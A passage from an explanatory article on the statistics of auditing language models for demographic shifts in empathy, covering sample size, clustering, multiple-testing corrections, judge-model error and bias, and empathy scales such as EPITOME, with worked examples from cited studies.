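Scorers, whether people or judge models, also add variation. If a scorer is equally harsh on every reply, the harshness cancels when that scorer rates both sides of a pair. On simulated therapy sessions, *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that differences in severity between judge models produced at least ten times as much variance as the choice of scenario or the randomness of replies, so using a different judge for each side could hide a small shift. Disagreement between scorers about which reply is better does not cancel. If one judge model gives lower scores to replies that mention religion, adding prompts will only make the estimate of that bias more precise, so the auditor needs more scorers.

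### Many variants of a few prompts

Auditors often write a few seed prompts and generate many variants of each. Suppose the 784 pairs come from 49 seeds with 16 variants each. If one seed describes a divorce, and the model's responses depend strongly on the user's gender in that setting, all 16 variants will probably show a large shift, so they are not 16 independent pieces of evidence.

A *clustered standard error* allows for this. For pair i from seed c, call the difference D_ic, and let D̄ be the average over all pairs. Then:

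SE = (1/n) × √[Σ_c (Σ_i (D_ic − D̄))²]

The inner sum adds the deviations within one seed. These largely cancel if they are unrelated, but if they all have the same sign they accumulate, and squaring the total makes the standard error larger.

If each seed produces m pairs, the variance of the average difference is about 1 + (m − 1) × ρ times what it would be with independent pairs, where ρ is the correlation between differences from the same seed. With 16 variants per seed and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 4. The 784 pairs then give only as much precision as 196 independent pairs, and the smallest shift that the test can reliably detect doubles to 0.12.

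Miller found that clustering made the standard error of a model's score 3.05 times as large on one reading test with several questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times as large on another. The size of the correction therefore depends on the data as well as on the number of variants.

### Revisions for small samples

The figure 1.96 comes from the bell curve, which describes averages of hundreds of pairs well but can be inaccurate for a few dozen. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated evaluations with known true values. Standard 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer questions. The paired and clustered intervals that Miller recommends were also too narrow in small samples.

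If no answer flips in 30 pairs, the standard formula gives a flip rate of exactly 0% with no uncertainty. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for simple proportions, runs from 0% to 11%. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues instead computed intervals by redrawing data at random from their 30 career-advice requests. Both Bowyer and colleagues and Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found in simulations that such intervals are unreliable in small samples. An interval from 30 requests that only just excludes zero is therefore weak evidence of a shift.

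Another response is to use a hierarchical model, which estimates the shift for each seed and the average shift across seeds together. If one seed with three variants shows a shift of 0.5 while the others average 0.05, the model treats part of the 0.5 as chance and moves that seed's estimate toward 0.05. It moves the estimate further when the seed has fewer variants. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommend Bayesian models of this kind for evaluations with fewer than about 20 data points, where they consider Miller's methods unreliable. Bayesian models require a prior, an initial assumption about which values are plausible, which affects the results most when data are scarce.

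The two approaches are closer than this dispute suggests. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows that a statistical model with a random effect for each question or cluster reproduces Miller's paired and clustered results for two language models and extends them to more than two. Neither approach can show how a language model would respond to kinds of prompts that nobody tried.

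### A hundred tests

If an auditor runs 100 tests and none has a true effect, about five will be significant at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.4%.

The Bonferroni correction that Yang and colleagues applied limits the chance of even one false alarm to at most 5%. For 100 tests, it lowers the threshold for each test to 0.05%. The 1.96 in the formula then becomes 3.48, and the example needs 1,867 pairs instead of 784. Holm's method gives the same guarantee but is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/100, the next with 5%/99 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

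The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that pass. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank k at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × k/100, and accepts every result up to that rank. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) tested such corrections on data with planted biases against particular combinations of attributes. Benjamini-Hochberg found more of the planted biases than the stricter corrections, but a much larger share of its findings were false. The method suits a first screen whose findings a second study will check.

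In their pain study, Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons across 24 model configurations. Chance alone could make up to about 69 of them significant at the 5% level, and none survived a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. They compared seven patient identities with the same replies about a White man. A few unusual replies about him could tilt all seven comparisons in the same direction, so their agreement would not count as seven independent findings.

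Corrections for multiple tests work only if the auditor counts every test. Someone who tries five prompts, three warmth scores and four subgroups, then reports the one striking result, has run up to 60 tests. *Preregistration* means recording the hypotheses, prompts, scores and tests before collecting the data. The record should also state when data collection will end, because adding pairs until a result becomes significant makes a false positive more likely.

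*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that preregistration is easy to evade with language models, because a researcher can run a released model privately, see what works and then register it as a prediction. It proposes registering the analysis for a model that does not exist yet. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), an audit of decisions about bank complaints, instead tested its main hypotheses once on held-back complaints and labeled every other claim as secondary, post hoc or exploratory.

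### Why small studies overstate what they find

Suppose the true shift is 0.06, as before, but the auditor collects only 50 pairs. The standard error is 0.085, so the observed average must reach 0.17 in either direction to be significant. Any significant result will be at least about 2.8 times the true shift in size. About 11% of such studies would reach significance, and their estimates would average about 0.21 in size, 3.4 times the true shift. About one in 28 of these estimates would have the wrong sign. With 784 pairs, significant results would overstate the shift by about an eighth on average.

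When power is lower, significant results overstate the effect more and point the wrong way more often. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin's simulation of a study with 6% power. Its significant results overstated the effect by a factor of 9.7 on average, and 24% of them pointed the wrong way. Reporting only the largest of many gaps exaggerates them further, which is a second reason to doubt the largest gaps in the career-advice study.

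An inflated estimate can also make the next study too small. An auditor who put the estimate of 0.21 into the sample-size formula would plan for 64 pairs. That study would have about a 13% chance of detecting the true shift of 0.06. It would probably miss the shift, which would look like evidence that the first result was false. It is safer to base the sample size on the smallest difference that matters for the intended use, whatever shift earlier studies reported.

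## Errors made by human raters, classifiers and judge models

Adding pairs reduces the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompts, but it does not correct the scorer's mistakes in labeling replies. The scorer can be a person, a classifier (a program trained to sort text into categories) or a judge model (a language model that scores other models' replies). These mistakes can hide a real shift or create a false one, depending on whether they are equally common on both sides of the pairs.

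### How mistakes shrink or create a gap

Suppose a scorer labels each reply as warm or not warm. The scorer's *sensitivity* is the share of warm replies that it labels warm, and its *specificity* is the share of the other replies that it labels not warm. If θ is the true share of warm replies, the share that the scorer labels warm is:

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

If sensitivity and specificity are the same on both sides, subtracting one side from the other gives:

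observed gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap

If a scorer correctly labels 85% of warm replies and 85% of the rest, the measured gap between two sets of replies is 0.7 times the true gap. If 40% of the replies on one side are warm and 44% on the other, the scorer labels 43% and 45.8% as warm, so a gap of 4 points appears as 2.8. The gap also becomes harder to detect, because mislabeling makes the labels differ in some pairs where both replies are warm or neither is. If exactly one reply is warm in 10% of pairs, a test with perfect labels needs about 480 pairs for 80% power. This scorer's labels would differ in about 30% of pairs if its mistakes on the two replies were independent, and the test would need about 3,030 pairs.

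Unequal errors can create a gap where none exists. Suppose half of the replies to each of two groups are warm, but the scorer's specificity is 0.85 for one group and 0.82 for the other. Out of every 100 replies, the scorer wrongly labels 7.5 as warm in the first group and 9 in the second, so a gap of 1.5 points appears from nothing. If only a tenth of the replies were warm, the false gap would be 2.7 points. For groups A and B, with each difference taken as B minus A, the general formula is:

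observed gap = (sensitivity_A + specificity_A − 1) × true gap + θ_B × difference in sensitivity − (1 − θ_B) × difference in specificity

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows a judge model ranking two small models wrongly on exam questions with known answers. Their true accuracy in math differed by only 0.3 points. According to the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, it differed by 4.6 points, and the less accurate model scored higher. The judge's error rates differed between the two models: its sensitivity and specificity summed to about 1.40 on one model's answers and 1.52 on the other's.

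In an audit of paired responses, the targeted edit can make scoring errors differ between the edited and unedited versions. A judge model usually reads the user's message along with the reply, so an added sentence about the user's religion can affect the score directly. Showing the judge the unedited message with both replies prevents this, although a reply that mentions the religion still reveals it.

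### How well raters agree

Nobody can look up whether a reply is warm, so researchers often treat expert labels as the truth and check how well the experts agree. Raw agreement is a poor guide, because two people who label at random will often match. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *The Curve Was Stable. The Judgment Was Not* (Kim, 2026) describes a study, published in *Communications AI & Computing*, in which three trained raters judged whether each of 1,500 model replies to moral dilemmas had stopped addressing the conflict, for instance by offering generic reassurance instead. Across these 4,500 judgments, raw agreement was about 0.57, but kappa was only 0.04 to 0.05. If two people answered at random and each said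 "yes" 66% of the time, they would agree on 55% of replies.

If the raters' disagreement came from independent mistakes about a fact, and the true answers were evenly split, each rater's sensitivity and specificity would sum to only about 1.2. A true gap of 4 points would then appear as less than 1 point in a single rater's labels.

Judge models can look better than they are for the same reason. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 of them on MT-Bench, a set of model replies that people had compared. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched human choices 85% of the time but had a kappa of 0.51. With two equally common answers, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Ties probably explain part of the difference, since the 85% excludes pairs that people called a tie.

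For empathy, it is more useful to compare raters' agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had experts, crowd workers and models rate 200 supportive conversations on 21 questions. The median weighted kappa, which counts a near miss as partial agreement, was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd workers.

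The model generally agreed most with the experts where the experts agreed most with each other. Pairs of experts scored 0.74 to 0.84 for agreement on whether a reply explored the person's experiences and feelings, and the model scored 0.76 against them. Experts scored 0.35 to 0.51 on whether the supporter dismissed the person's emotions, and the model scored only 0.17. An auditor therefore could not rely on this model to detect whether replies had become more dismissive.

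Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, made a similar comparison with newer models. They collected about 9,000 GPT-5.6 replies to posts by people venting or seeking advice, after telling the model to act as a friend or a therapist or giving it no role. They scored how much each reply soothed the writer, reframed the situation or endorsed the writer's view of it. Two clinically trained raters, two judge models and 94 members of the public then rated overlapping subsets. The table gives weighted kappas for about 60 replies.

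| Comparison | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert with the other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Expert average with Qwen3.8-Max | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Expert average with Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Expert average with lay average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

Averaging two experts removes some of their individual noise, so the judge models' higher figures for endorsement don't mean that they outperformed the experts. By majority vote, the lay raters caught only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts had marked, a sensitivity of 60%, with a specificity of 86%. These rates make the factor in the formula 0.46. The judge models marked friend replies as agreeing with the user's interpretation of events 13 percentage points more often than therapist replies. If that were the true gap, lay labels with these error rates would show a gap of about 6 points.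 Lay raters also found the two kinds of reply about equally helpful, so an audit based on user satisfaction would have missed the difference.

A scorer can agree well with human raters over a varied set of replies and still fail to tell two similar replies apart. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analyzed 350,000 judgments and found that when all the systems used current frontier models, real differences between systems explained only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variation in scores on three of four question sets. Paired responses are often at least as similar as the responses from those systems, so an auditor should also check how well the differences between the scorer's ratings within each pair match the differences between human ratings.

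### Scoring one reply or choosing between two

A judge that gives whole-number scores from 0 to 5 will often score both replies in a pair the same. Asking the judge which reply is warmer can reveal a difference too small to change the score, but it doesn't show how large the difference is.

Anand found that choosing also reduces disagreement about which system is better. When a single judge scores replies one at a time, the reliability of the results has a ceiling:

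ceiling = σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_sj)

Here σ²_s is the variance between systems and σ²_sj is the variance that arises because judges favor different systems. The number of prompts does not appear in the formula, so adding prompts cannot raise the ceiling. For current judge models, the ceiling ranged from 0.80 to 0.93 across the four question sets, and it rose to 0.99 when judges chose between two replies.

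By contrast, *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that when one reply contained irrelevant features that appealed to the judge, choices between two replies flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for separate scores. The two findings are compatible if direct comparison makes judges more sensitive to all differences, relevant or not.

The order of the replies is one such irrelevant difference. In Anand's data, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first. An auditor who always put the reply to the male user first could report a gap of that size even if the replies were unbiased.

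The direction of this preference can change with the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favored the reply shown first on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries of texts, the same model chose by position alone in 300 pairs, picking the second summary in 273 of them. Repeating the question doesn't expose this preference. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, gave nearly the same verdicts every time, but their choices depended heavily on position.

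The usual remedy for a judge's bias toward one position is to ask it twice, swapping the order of the replies, and average the verdicts. If the judge picks whichever reply comes first both times, each reply gets one win and the bias cancels. But the pair then counts as a tie, which hides any real difference between the replies. This can affect a large share of the data. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four older open-weight judges switched to the other reply in 55% of pairs after a swap, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

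### Length and family resemblance

If a targeted edit makes replies longer, a judge biased toward long replies may record a shift in warmth even if only the length changed. Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, although they tested only one set of instructions. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three of its four judges.

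Adjusting for length can remove a real difference as well as a judging error. In the study by Chi and colleagues, the therapist replies soothed more than the friend replies, but the difference was no longer reliable after the adjustment. Length may have misled the judges, or the therapist replies may have soothed more because they contained more. The difference in endorsement grew after the adjustment, so length does not explain it.

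Judge models can also favor replies from their own model family. A strong family wins often under any judge, so a high win rate under its own judge isn't enough to show bias. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared each family's results under its own judge with its results under the other three families' judges. All four families did better under their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. A simpler comparison had made Qwen's judge look very biased and Yi's look unbiased, but each favored its own family by 7.6 points. Text from a judge's own family was more predictable to that judge, and accounting for this shrank the effect by 61%.

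Not every judge model favors its own family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favored their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points less favorable to its own. This bias should largely cancel when the same model writes both replies in an edited-prompt test. The risk of error is greater when an auditor compares two companies' models, or an old version of a model with a new one whose style is closer to the judge's.

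### When the judge is updated

An auditor who scores last year's replies with one version of a judge model and this year's with the next cannot tell whether a change in scores comes from the replies or the judge. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave the same research proposals to old and new versions of three judges. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations, a larger shift than the 0.21 standard deviations by which the friend role raised endorsement in the study by Chi and colleagues. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific justification for each.

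If a new judge model is uniformly more lenient than the old one, the auditor only has to correct its scores. If it ranks replies differently, the auditor has to rescore the old replies, and if it no longer distinguishes between replies, the auditor shouldn't use it. Zhang and Yang propose testing a new version with about 200 calls on a fixed set of items before adopting it.

Rescoring a small set of outputs can detect when a new judge version grades more harshly or leniently. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, studied five changes of judge version in essay grading. All five shifted the average score, by up to 133 points out of 1,000, and rescoring the same 20 essays detected four of the shifts. Averaging repeated scores from one judge made them more stable but no closer to human grades.

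*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a method for continuous monitoring in which the current judge repeatedly rescores a fixed set of human-labeled texts. A change in the monitored product cannot alter those texts, so a change in their scores must come from the judge. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the method identified the judge as the source of the change in all 60 runs. An ordinary significance test, repeated after every new observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

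### Correcting many machine scores with a few human labels

If people label a sample of the replies, the auditor can estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity and solve the misclassification formula for the true rate:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the first example, this correction turns 43% and 45.8% back into 40% and 44%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives confidence intervals that include the uncertainty in the human-labeled sample. In one of its cases, with sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.7, an interval narrower than 10 percentage points required about 200 human labels, even with unlimited machine scores.

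Applying one set of error rates to both sides of a comparison is risky. Fiedler simulated a judge whose sensitivity and specificity summed to 1.3 for one model and 1.6 for the other, and the shared correction gave a worse comparison than the raw scores. On real biology questions, a shared correction favored the wrong model with high confidence. Checking that the error rates are equal requires many human labels. Reliably detecting the 3-point difference in specificity from the earlier example would take over 2,200 human-labeled replies per group that are truly not warm.

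*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, avoids assuming equal errors. Fiedler describes a refined version, PPI++, which an auditor can apply to the differences within pairs:

shift = H + λ × (J_all − J_labeled)

H is the average difference in people's ratings of the labeled pairs, J_labeled is the average difference in the judge's ratings of those pairs, and J_all is the judge's average across all the pairs. The weight λ, often between 0 and 1, depends on how closely the judge's ratings track people's. Suppose the average shift is 0.07 in people's ratings of 300 pairs, 0.12 in the judge's ratings of those pairs, and 0.10 in its ratings of all 5,000. With λ at 1, the estimate is 0.07 + (0.10 − 0.12), or 0.05.

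The reduction in human labeling depends on r, the correlation between the judge's and people's differences within pairs. With very many machine-scored pairs and the best λ, the number of human-labeled pairs needed falls to 1 − r² times the usual number. The earlier sample-size example, which needed 784 human-labeled pairs, would need about 400 if r is 0.7 and about 710 if r is 0.3. The labeled pairs should be a random sample of all the pairs, because the method can be biased when the two sets differ, as Lee and colleagues show.

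### Error or a difference in values

Lee and colleagues assume that human raters agree or that a fixed rule settles their disagreements. Their correction therefore moves the judge's scores toward the rule's answer, which improves the scores only if that answer is right.

Ambiguity, different thresholds and plain mistakes could all contribute to the raters' disagreement about moral conflict, so Kim declined to interpret it as either noise or proof of differing values. More data could partly separate these causes. If raters reverse their own labels when they see the same replies again weeks later, much of the disagreement is noise. If they agree more when given a clearer definition, the original question was ambiguous. Disagreement that remains after both checks is more likely to reflect different standards.

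The choice of reference raters depends on what the auditor wants to know. Trained raters are the better reference for whether a reply agrees with the user's account of a quarrel, because that can be judged from the text. Whether a reply makes someone feel understood depends on that person. On six of nine such questions, Kumar and colleagues found that crowd workers came closer than experts to the ratings of the people who had sought support (median kappas of 0.33 and 0.11). They caution that the crowd workers and support seekers may have agreed more simply because both rated generously.

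When groups of raters hold stable but opposed standards, for example about replies that mention prayer, one group may see a change as an improvement and another as a decline. These perceived shifts can cancel in a signed average, just as opposite changes across pairs do. Reporting the average separately for each group would reveal them.

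## Measuring shifts in empathy

Psychologists usually distinguish *affective empathy*, which is sharing another person's emotion, from *cognitive empathy*, which is understanding it. In a written reply, an auditor can only look for words that express one or the other. *The Biased Oracle* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives "I feel sad for you and am here with you" as an example of affective empathy and "I know you are sad and this is hard for you" as an example of cognitive empathy.

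Researchers don't use the terms consistently. Yao and colleagues define affective empathy as how far a reply shares and validates the patient's feelings. Malik and colleagues use the term for a model's ability to name the emotion in a message, and they count everything about the reply, including its warmth, as cognitive empathy. Two studies can therefore report shifts in "affective empathy" that are largely unrelated.

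### Scoring one reply

Several of these audits use EPITOME, a scale that Sharma, Miner and colleagues introduced in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (2020). They designed it for online forums where untrained volunteers answer people in distress. Scorers read both the post and the reply. The examples below, all replies to someone about to have an anxiety attack, illustrate scores of 1 and 2 on each element.

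| Element | What the reply does | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | Expresses warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations | Conveys an understanding of the person's experience | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations | Asks about what the post leaves unsaid | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

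A reply that only gives advice, such as "Try talking to friends", scores 0 on all three, however useful the advice is.

The invented reply to the sleepless writer at the start was "That sounds exhausting. What has been weighing on you most?" "Exhausting" names a feeling that the writer implied, so interpretations score 2. The question would suit almost any post, so explorations score 1. The reply is kind but expresses no concern of its own, so a strict scorer would give emotional reactions 0, for a total of 3 out of 6.

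The reply to the gay writer adds "especially when people close to you may not accept who you are". The Interpretations score is already at its maximum, so the total is still 3. EPITOME therefore shows no shift between the two replies, although this one attributes the distress to something the writer never mentioned. The scale measures whether a reply conveys an understanding, so a confident wrong guess can score as high as a correct one.

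Some scores are also rare for some elements. Sharma and colleagues' trained crowd workers scored 10,143 pairs of posts and replies. Only 3% of the replies had a weak interpretation (a score of 1), and only 6% had a strong emotional reaction (a score of 2). A change in the average for interpretations therefore mostly reflects replies that move between 0 and 2.

Most audits replace the human scorers with a classifier trained on their labels. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) mentions an earlier finding that such classifiers tend to score the reply without using the post. This helps in a paired test because an identity added to the post cannot directly change the score. But without using the post, a classifier cannot distinguish an apt interpretation from a stock phrase.

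### Word lists, judge models and recipients

The simplest alternative is to count words. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) measures the share of a text's words in categories such as positive emotion or sadness. It always gives the same text the same score, so it adds no scoring noise. But counting emotion words can't distinguish "I'm sorry you feel sad" from "I'm not sorry you feel sad", because both contain the same ones.

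*Your Mileage May Vary* (Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco, 2025) compared word counts with people's opinions of nine models' replies to personal dilemmas. Llama-3-70B used the smallest share of emotion words, 1.78 standard deviations below the average of the nine. But raters described it as emotionally intelligent in 82% of its evaluations, compared with 58% for Qwen1.5-110B, which used an average share. An auditor who ranked these two models by their share of emotion words would have put them in the wrong order.

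A judge model can take the whole sentence into account, but the scores depend on which model is the judge. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 rate the affective empathy of the same replies, and the two models' scores correlated at 0.46 for Claude's replies and 0.28 for GPT-4o's.

None of these methods measures what the recipient feels. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the empathy a reply expresses may differ from the empathy its reader perceives. They did not ask the people seeking support to rate the replies, because doing so in such a sensitive setting is difficult and ethically risky.

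### Race and GPT-4's replies

An early audit with EPITOME shows how much a comparison's design affects what it can measure. In work on GPT-4 completed in early 2024, Gabriel and colleagues first asked two licensed clinical psychologists to score replies to 50 posts from mental health forums. Each post had one reply, written by either a forum member or GPT-4. The clinicians' average scores for emotional reactions were 0.86 and 1.11 for GPT-4, against 0.23 and 0.50 for forum members. GPT-4 also scored higher on explorations and about the same on interpretations. The researchers had removed demographic details from the posts, so this comparison could not measure bias.

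For the bias tests, the researchers trained a separate classifier for each element. The classifiers were good at detecting whether an element was present, but the reported checks do not show how well they distinguished weak from strong. GPT-4's averages for emotional reactions were between 1.28 and 1.43, so they depend on that distinction.

The classifiers may also have missed much of the understanding in GPT-4's replies. The overall score of 0.53 for the unaltered posts is the average of the scores for emotional reactions (1.39), explorations (0.12) and interpretations, so the interpretations score must be about 0.08. The clinicians had given GPT-4 0.75 and 0.93 for interpretations. The clinicians and classifiers scored different replies, but the gap is very large.

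The team then took 11 posts from which GPT-4 could not guess anything about the writer and edited each to state or imply a race and gender. These are GPT-4's overall scores:

| Writer | Implied | Stated |
|---|---|---|
| Black woman | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Black man | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| White woman | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| White man | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The highest and lowest scores both belong to women whose posts stated their race, but men do not show the same pattern. The four averages for Black writers have a mean of 0.503, and the four for White writers have a mean of 0.508. Scores for crowd workers' replies to the same posts varied more, from 0.34 to 0.54.

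Gabriel and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 64 samples to detect a moderate effect, which is the usual figure per group for an effect size of 0.5. If emotional reactions have a standard deviation of 0.6, the 0.14-point gap between posters stated to be Black women and those stated to be White women is an effect size of 0.23, and detecting it would take about 290 samples per group. The edited versions come from only 11 original posts, so they are weak evidence for or against bias.

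For the real posts, the team had GPT-4 infer each writer's race, which gave 253 posts by people inferred to be Black, 58 Asian, 47 White and 520 of unknown race. GPT-4's replies to Black writers scored lower, and this finding drew attention. In the abstract, Gabriel and colleagues put the gap at 2% to 13% relative to writers of unknown race. The introduction gives 2% to 15%, apparently because it also includes comparisons with White writers. Replies to Black and White writers differed significantly in emotional reactions for three of the five instructions the team gave GPT-4.

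This comparison cannot isolate the effect of race, because the posts differed in many other ways. The team collected them from 26 forums, including r/BlackMentalHealth and r/blackladies, and GPT-4 inferred race from content such as a mention of knotless braids. People in one forum might more often ask how to find a therapist, while people in another might more often describe a bad night. The first kind of post invites advice, which scores 0 on EPITOME, and the second invites sympathy, so the replies would score differently even if GPT-4 ignored race.

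Forum members' replies to the real posts showed a similar gap, averaging 0.447 for writers inferred to be Black and 0.503 for both White writers and those of unknown race. GPT-4 and the forum members could share a bias, or both could have responded to the same differences between posts.

The racial labels are uncertain as well. One author checked 100 of GPT-4's guesses and agreed with 94% of those about race. But a method that estimated race from dialect labeled 480 of 499 posts in r/BlackMentalHealth as White.

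The audit therefore found a disparity between groups of real posts without establishing its cause. To isolate the effect of race, an auditor could take a few hundred of those posts, change only the cues to the writer's race, and compare the resulting shift in empathy with the shift from a benign edit of the same size.

### Personas and diagnoses

Later studies used edited prompts on a larger scale. Malik and colleagues gave four models, including GPT-4o Mini and DeepSeek-V3, 300 first-person accounts of emotional events. They paired each account with 315 personas made from combinations of age, gender and culture.

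The size of a shift depended on what else the prompt said about the person. When the prompt said only that the user was 55 or older, LLaMA-3-70B's score for explorations fell by 0.67 points. When the persona could also include a gender and a culture, adding the same age lowered the score by 0.003. This may be because the age-only test compares a described user with an undescribed one, so it includes the effect of adding any description. The study did not include a benign edit to measure that effect.

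Across the models, users from Confucian cultures generally received the lowest scores. LLaMA's replies to them were also unusually likely to contain the words "filial" and "piety", which suggests that the model was responding partly to a cultural stereotype instead of the user's own feelings. The results for "affective" empathy are harder to use because the models named the right emotion in only 12% to 18% of cases, so a persona mostly changed one wrong answer into another.

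Yao and colleagues studied how models deliver bad news. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 to write what a doctor would say to a patient with obesity, pancreatic cancer, Alzheimer's disease or chronic heart disease. The 156 prompts varied the patient's age, sex, education and origin (European, African or Asian). Both models then rated all the replies from 1 to 3.

The clearest personal difference was in education, where patients with a medical degree received less affective empathy than those with a high school diploma or less.

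| Writer of the reply | Judge | Gap between high school and medical degree |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | GPT-4o | 0.50 |
| Claude | Claude | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | Claude | 0.08 (not significant) |

The last two rows describe the same replies, so the evidence for a gap is much stronger for Claude's writing than for GPT-4o's. Part of the gap may come from age. All 12 prompts about children were in the lowest education group, and GPT-4o scored replies to children higher than replies to middle-aged adults. If those 12 prompts scored about half a point above the rest, they would raise the average for that group of 60 by 0.1.

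Neither judge found a significant difference by sex or origin. But with 78 replies for each sex and a standard deviation of about 0.5, a comparison between the sexes could reliably detect only a gap of about 0.22 points or more. Cognitive empathy averaged above 2.8 out of 3, which left little room to detect a difference.

Four members of the research team also rated a small set of GPT-4o's replies, and they scored replies to African women lower on affective empathy than replies to European women. The p-value was 0.029, but this was one of six such tests on about ten replies per group, so the difference could plausibly be due to chance. The judge models' scores differed in the same direction, but not significantly. A larger study with human raters would be worth running before anyone concludes that origin makes no difference.

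### When a different tone is appropriate

Doctors adjust how they speak to each patient, so a shift in a model's empathy between two patients is not necessarily a fault. Malik and colleagues leave open whether a model should show everyone the same empathy or tailor it to the person. The diagnosis study shows why the answer depends on the kind of adjustment.

Claude wrote at about a seventh-grade reading level for patients with a high school education or less, and at a twelfth-grade level for those with medical degrees. The difference in reading level is easy to defend because training affects how much technical language a person can follow. The loss of warmth is harder to defend, since a doctor with pancreatic cancer understands the prognosis better than most patients do, but there is no reason to expect that doctor to be less afraid. Some doctors may prefer a direct tone, which could be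 tested by having medically trained patients rate both versions without telling them which one the model wrote for them.

People's preferences differ. Wang and colleagues divided about 200 raters by their scores on an empathy questionnaire. Of nine models, raters with high scores ranked Llama-3-70B in the top two, while those with low scores ranked Qwen1.5-110B in the top two.

But demographic groups are a poor guide to these preferences. Women in the study averaged 3.18 out of 5 for affective empathy and men 2.97, with standard deviations of just over 0.5. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen woman would score higher than a randomly chosen man only about 61% of the time. A model that chose its tone by gender would misjudge many people.

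Adapting to what a user has said is safer than adapting to the user's country. A reply about filial piety may show that the model has understood a user who wrote about a duty to their parents, but it is a guess based on a stereotype if the model knows only where the user is from.

### Whether recipients feel the difference

In *Empathy on Demand*, Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026) make a rare comparison between a judge model's scores and recipients' ratings. They collected 3,652 supportive replies to people who had received one of six abusive online comments. Laypeople, mental health professionals and four language models wrote the replies, and GPT-4o rated each reply from 1 to 7.

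Next, 431 people imagined that they had received one of the comments and asked for support. Each read one typical reply from GPT-4o, one from a layperson and one from a professional, and rated the replies on the same three qualities. The table compares language models with professionals.

| Quality | Models, by judge | Professionals, by judge | Gap | GPT-4o, by recipients | Professionals, by recipients | Gap |
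|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective-taking | 5.86 | 2.64 | 3.22 | 4.95 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Emotional validation | 5.92 | 2.44 | 3.48 | 5.25 | 4.07 | 1.18 |
| Action orientation | 6.82 | 2.74 | 4.08 | 5.22 | 3.61 | 1.61 |

Recipients noticed the same differences as the judge, but their ratings differed by only a fifth to two fifths as much. They felt more heard and more able to cope after reading GPT-4o's replies than after reading professionals' replies (5.43 against 4.15 for feeling heard). The pattern was similar among the 239 participants who had experienced online harassment.

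It is not safe to infer from these fractions that recipients barely feel a small shift in a judge's score, as another comparison in the same data shows. The judge gave laypeople 2.60 for emotional validation and professionals 2.44, a difference that was not significant. Recipients gave them 4.38 and 4.07, a significant difference about twice as large. The two sets of ratings cover different samples of replies, which may explain some of the mismatch, but an auditor still can't assume that a shift too small for the judge to detect is too small for people to feel.

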